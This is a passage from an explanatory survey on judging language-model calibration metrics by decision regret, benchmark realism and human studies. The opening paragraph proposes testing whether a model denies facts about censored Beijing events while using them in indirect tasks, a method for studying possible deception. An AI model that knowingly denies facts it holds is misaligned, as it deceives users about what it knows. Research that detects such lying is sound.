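A tester could look for the belief the way Cooney and colleagues looked for the user's gender, by giving the model tasks that depend on the censored fact but don't ask about it. For example, the model could put a list of events in Beijing in order or correct the dates in a historian's notes. If it used the right facts in these tasks but denied them when asked directly, the case for a lie would be much stronger. The same tasks on equally obscure subjects that the developer had no reason to censor would be a control, because a model that contradicts itself just as often about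 those is probably unsure of its facts rather than hiding them.

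## Whether a better score leads to better decisions

A metric can measure calibration accurately and still be a poor guide to choosing a model. People use a model's confidence to make decisions, such as whether to act on an answer or check it first. Researchers can therefore also validate a metric for a given purpose by testing whether the models that score better on it serve that purpose better.

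### Regret

Suppose a user can accept a model's answer or discard it. Accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 1 point, and discarding earns nothing. Accepting then gains points on average if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, that chance must be above two thirds.

Regret is the payoff the user loses by treating the model's confidence as the true chance. Suppose two models each state two confidence levels equally often. Model A is right 20% of the time when it states 0.4 and 80% of the time when it states 0.6. Model B is right 40% of the time when it states 0.6 and 70% of the time when it states 0.9. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 at every level, so both models have an ECE of 0.2.

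| Cost of a wrong answer | Model | Payoff per answer if the user trusts the confidence | Payoff if the user knows the true chances | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

When a wrong answer loses 1 point, A's miscalibration doesn't harm its user's decisions, because 0.4 and 20% are both below the threshold and 0.6 and 80% are both above it, but B's user accepts a group of answers that are mostly wrong. When a wrong answer loses 2 points, A's user discards answers that are right 80% of the time, and B's user makes the right choice for both groups.

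The other common metrics don't show this problem. A has the better Brier score (0.20 against 0.265) and the better AUROC (0.80 against 0.65), but a user who faces the higher cost and takes the percentages at face value earns more with B.

Model A's figures come from a rain-forecasting example in Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024). They argue that ECE often overstates the harm from miscalibration, which harms a user only when the stated and true chances fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose a model's confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are about 0.1 too high throughout, so its ECE is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, only the answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 lead to a wrong choice. These are about a tenth of all answers, and each loses the user 0.1 points on average, so the regret is about 0.01.

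### Worst cases over many decisions

Developers rarely know how much a wrong answer will harm each user, so theorists have defined measures that take the largest regret over all decision tasks whose payoffs fall within a fixed range.

Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss (CDL) is the most that any user could gain if someone recalibrated the model's confidences. With payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that

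ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

An ECE of 0.2 therefore guarantees that no user loses more than 0.4 per decision. A sharper formula in the same paper puts the CDL of both A and B between 0.1 and 0.2. The measure gives every user a guarantee, but a particular user can't use it to choose between the two models.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares a user who acts on each forecast with one who ignores the forecasts and always assumes the overall frequency. The U-calibration error is the largest regret, relative to this simpler strategy, among all users with payoffs between −1 and 1.

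They wanted an alternative to scores such as Brier's, which can favor a forecaster who leaves a user worse off. In their example, half of a long series of events happen. A forecaster who says 0% or 100% each time and is right 80% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A bettor can bet on each event, to win 0.9 or lose 0.1, or against it, to win 0.1 or lose 0.9. Betting on an event is profitable on average if its chance is above 10%. Someone who follows the forecaster earns an average of 0.3 per event, while someone who assumes 50% bets on every event and earns 0.4. The difference comes from the forecaster's "0%" events, which happen 20% of the time, often enough to be worth betting on.

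Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a good score on a single proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that every user will do at least nearly as well with the forecasts as with the overall frequency. A low ECE does, because a user's regret against the overall frequency is at most four times the ECE. They also show that simple threshold decisions are enough to find the worst-case regret to within a factor of two, so a tester can estimate it by calculating the regret at every threshold from 0 to 1.

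A low U-calibration error is a weaker guarantee than a low CDL. Model A's U-calibration error is zero because, at every threshold, its user does at least as well as someone who assumes that each answer has a 50% chance of being right. Yet Model A's user still gives up 0.20 points per answer when the penalty for an error is 2 points. Model B's U-calibration error is above zero. At a threshold of 0.8, for example, its user accepts answers that are right only 70% of the time, while someone who assumed the overall accuracy of 55% would do better by discarding them all.

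### A reward for exaggerated doubt

Model A understates how much it knows, and U-calibration doesn't penalize it. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that U-calibration can even reward such understatement. In the paper's example, half of the events have a true chance of 1/5 and half have a true chance of 4/5. A forecaster who reports 2/5 and 3/5 has a lower expected error than one who reports the true chances.

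The reason is chance variation. Suppose a test has 50 events of each kind, and 11 of the less likely ones happen instead of the expected 10. A user who acts whenever the chance is above 21% would do nothing after a truthful forecast of 20%. Someone who assumed 50% would have acted every time and done slightly better, so the truthful forecaster gets a small error. A forecast of 40% would also have made the user act, leaving no regret. The exaggerating forecaster gets a positive error only if more than 40% of the unlikely events happen, or fewer than 60% of the likely ones, which occurs in well under 1% of tests.

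The exaggeration can harm users. For example, someone who should act only when the chance is above 30% would act on events with a 20% chance. U-calibration doesn't count this loss because a person who assumed a 50% chance would have made the same mistake.

Qiao and Zhao propose the step calibration error instead:

step calibration error = max over α of | Σ over pₜ ≤ α of (xₜ − pₜ) |

Here pₜ is the forecast of event t, xₜ is its outcome and α is a cutoff. For the 100 events above, the measure's expected value is about 10 for the exaggerating forecaster and about 4 for the truthful one. The measure still limits every user's regret against the overall frequency. Their final version averages the measure over random subsets of the events, as Haghtalab and colleagues did with the smooth calibration error. With this version, truthful forecasts of independent events score within a constant factor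 of the best achievable score. They also prove that no complete measure that limits every user's regret can be truthful for all sequences of events, but this conflict largely disappears if the true chances include a little random noise.

### Estimating the loss from a test

A guarantee about decisions is useful only if a tester can check it. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, note that ECE offers such a guarantee but can't be estimated in many practical cases, while the distance to calibration can be estimated but doesn't offer the guarantee. They propose a cutoff calibration error, which is essentially the step calibration error. Its guarantee covers only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order.

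CDL has the same problem as ECE without bins. If no two confidences are equal, someone could correct each one to match its outcome after the fact, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears to cause a large loss. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having users round each confidence before acting on it, so that many answers share the same value and the tester can estimate the loss. If users round down to the bin edges, their loss is at most twice the ECE of the rounded confidences, which gives ordinary binned ECE a meaning for decisions that it otherwise lacks. The paper's own measure, soft-binned CDL, picks the degree of rounding automatically and needs fewer answers when tests are very large.

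They also tested validation by use directly. They simulated 200 populations, fitted a simple predictor to each and calculated the regret of a user with a threshold of 0.35. Then they compared how each calibration measure ranked the populations with how regret ranked them. The rankings matched well for ECE with 10 bins, the cutoff error and the soft-binned CDL, but not for the smooth calibration error. When they reversed the predictions, so that a forecast of 0.8 became 0.2, the cutoff error no longer correlated with regret, while the soft-binned CDL still correlated moderately and ECE highly.

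Plain binned ECE therefore tracked this user's losses at least as well as the newer metrics did. The test put the soft-binned CDL at a disadvantage because the simulated user didn't round. It also covered only one threshold and one family of simulated populations, and few real models are less accurate when they are more confident.

### What developers test on

These results assume a user who knows the payoffs and follows the stated confidence exactly, but people may do neither. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 uncertainty methods for language models that developers had presented as a way to help people make decisions. They argue that developers choose benchmarks that don't resemble real use and metrics that have little to do with how much users benefit.

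They examined the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the methods' papers had used:

- 17 consist of question answering or commonsense reasoning, while a collection of real chatbot conversations contained only 6.3% factual questions.
- 15 offer a fixed set of options, which real users seldom do.
- 6 have a meaningful connection to a task for which someone might consult a language model, and 5 of these also have realistic inputs.
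- 2, both built from real Google searches, also require notable effort from people.
- None involves decisions with harmful consequences.
- 1 deliberately includes questions with more than one acceptable answer.

Some of these counts depend on judgment. Devic and colleagues reject TriviaQA because they think people need answers to obscure trivia only in contests, where they couldn't use a chatbot. They also classify two sets of medical questions as benchmarks without harmful consequences, although a wrong answer to the same question in a clinic could hurt someone.

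The counts are good evidence that the benchmarks are unrepresentative, but the claim about metrics has less direct support. To show that a better AUROC doesn't help users, someone would have to measure both the AUROC and the benefit to them, and Devic and colleagues note that studies with people are rare.

### Showing people a model's confidence

One such study, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), generated yes-or-no reasoning questions from Wikidata and recruited participants online. Each participant answered, stated a confidence and then had a chance to revise both. Before revising, one group saw a language model's answer, a second saw the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1 8B.

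People who saw a model's answer became 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. The gap between the two, overconfidence, had been about 4 points in an earlier experiment without help from a model. It rose by 4.2 points in the group that saw only the answer and by 7.6 points in the group that also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy.

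The results depended heavily on how confident the model was. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the control group.

| Model's stated confidence | What participants saw | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | answer | −3.3 | +13.3 |
| 80% to 90% | answer and confidence | −2.8 | +16.0 |
| above 90% | answer | +10.3 | −0.5 |
| above 90% | answer and confidence | +12.5 | +4.1 |

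The stated confidences were much too high. GPT-4o was right only about 41% of the time when it stated 85%, according to Sun and colleagues' fitted line. Participants in a separate experiment got 66% of such questions right on their own, so showing people "85%" encouraged them to trust advice that was probably worse than their own judgment.

The experiment shows that giving users poorly calibrated confidence percentages can harm their judgment. It can't show whether a lower ECE would help them, because it varied whether users saw the percentages, not how well calibrated the percentages were. A direct test would give two groups the same answers, with raw percentages for one group and recalibrated percentages for the other, and compare the groups' decisions.

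Sun and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on what people already know. People's average confidence on a question had a correlation of only 0.082 with the models' average confidence, so people often got help on questions where the model was no less reliable than usual. If both had been unsure about the same questions, the advice would have helped less. No calibration metric captures this, because they all measure only the model.

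### Stable errors

A more basic problem is that a confidence score may measure only how consistent a model is with itself. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, that this is true of most uncertainty methods for language models, which they describe as a form of clustering. Semantic entropy, for instance, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. If a model gives the same wrong date for a treaty in all ten samples, there is one group and the measured uncertainty is zero.

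They also apply the argument to methods that build a network of similar answers, and to P(True), which they argue tests how close an answer is to the model's own beliefs. They don't apply it to token-level entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, or classifiers trained on correctness labels.

Part of their evidence is that the methods differ on which questions are uncertain. From a set of school science questions, they selected the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. They then compared pairs of methods by dividing the number of questions in both selections by the number in either. This overlap was 0.134 for semantic entropy and a network method, and 0.080 for semantic entropy and P(True). Two random selections would give about 0.05. Such low overlap is a real problem for anyone choosing a method, but it fits poorly with the claim that all the methods measure the same thing.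 If they all measured consistency well, their selections should overlap more.

The best objection, which Chen and colleagues discuss, is that an uncertainty score should measure the model's own confidence. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training data, a high confidence score accurately reflects its state, and the fault lies in the model. They answer that a score is useless as a safeguard if it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, and that researchers already use AUROC to judge these methods by how well their scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

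Both sides are right about different uses of a score. People deciding whether to act on an answer need a score that tracks correctness, while honesty researchers need to know what the model believes. The MASK benchmark relies on consistent answers to identify those beliefs.

Consistency can still be useful for decisions when a model repeats the same errors across samples. If a model is right 85% of the time when all ten samples agree, recalibration can replace a confidence of 1 with 0.85. A user with a threshold of 0.7 can reasonably accept all those answers. The score still can't identify the 15% that are wrong, so a user with a threshold of 0.95 would have to discard or check every answer. Separating the right answers from the wrong ones requires other information, such as a search of reliable documents or a classifier trained on labelled answers.

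### From one task to another

Evidence that a metric is useful for one task may not apply to another. Suppose a company can have experts correct half of a model's answers and sends them the half with the lowest confidence. After the corrections, 10 of every 100 answers are still wrong with model A, compared with 15 with model B. Model A also has the higher AUROC, which is a good guide here because only the order of the confidences matters. But model A is the worse choice for a user who relies on the stated percentages and loses 2 points per error.

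Chen and colleagues' preferred test suits some users better than others. It measures how many errors a method flags while raising false alarms on fewer than one in 1,000 right answers. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks, where identifying even a few people with near certainty is a serious breach. A hospital might accept many false alarms to catch nearly every dangerous mistake. It would need to know how many false alarms a method raises when it catches, say, 99% of the errors, and a method that does well on Chen and colleagues' test could do badly on this measure.

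Whether advice helps also depends on the task. Sun and colleagues show this with an economic model in which people choose how much to invest in an answer. If the payoff depends only on being right, as in a quiz, advice that raises accuracy helps even if it makes people overconfident. If people invest more when they feel surer, overconfidence makes them invest too much, and the loss can outweigh the gain in accuracy. In a trial that counted only correct answers, the models' advice would look helpful even if it cost investors money.
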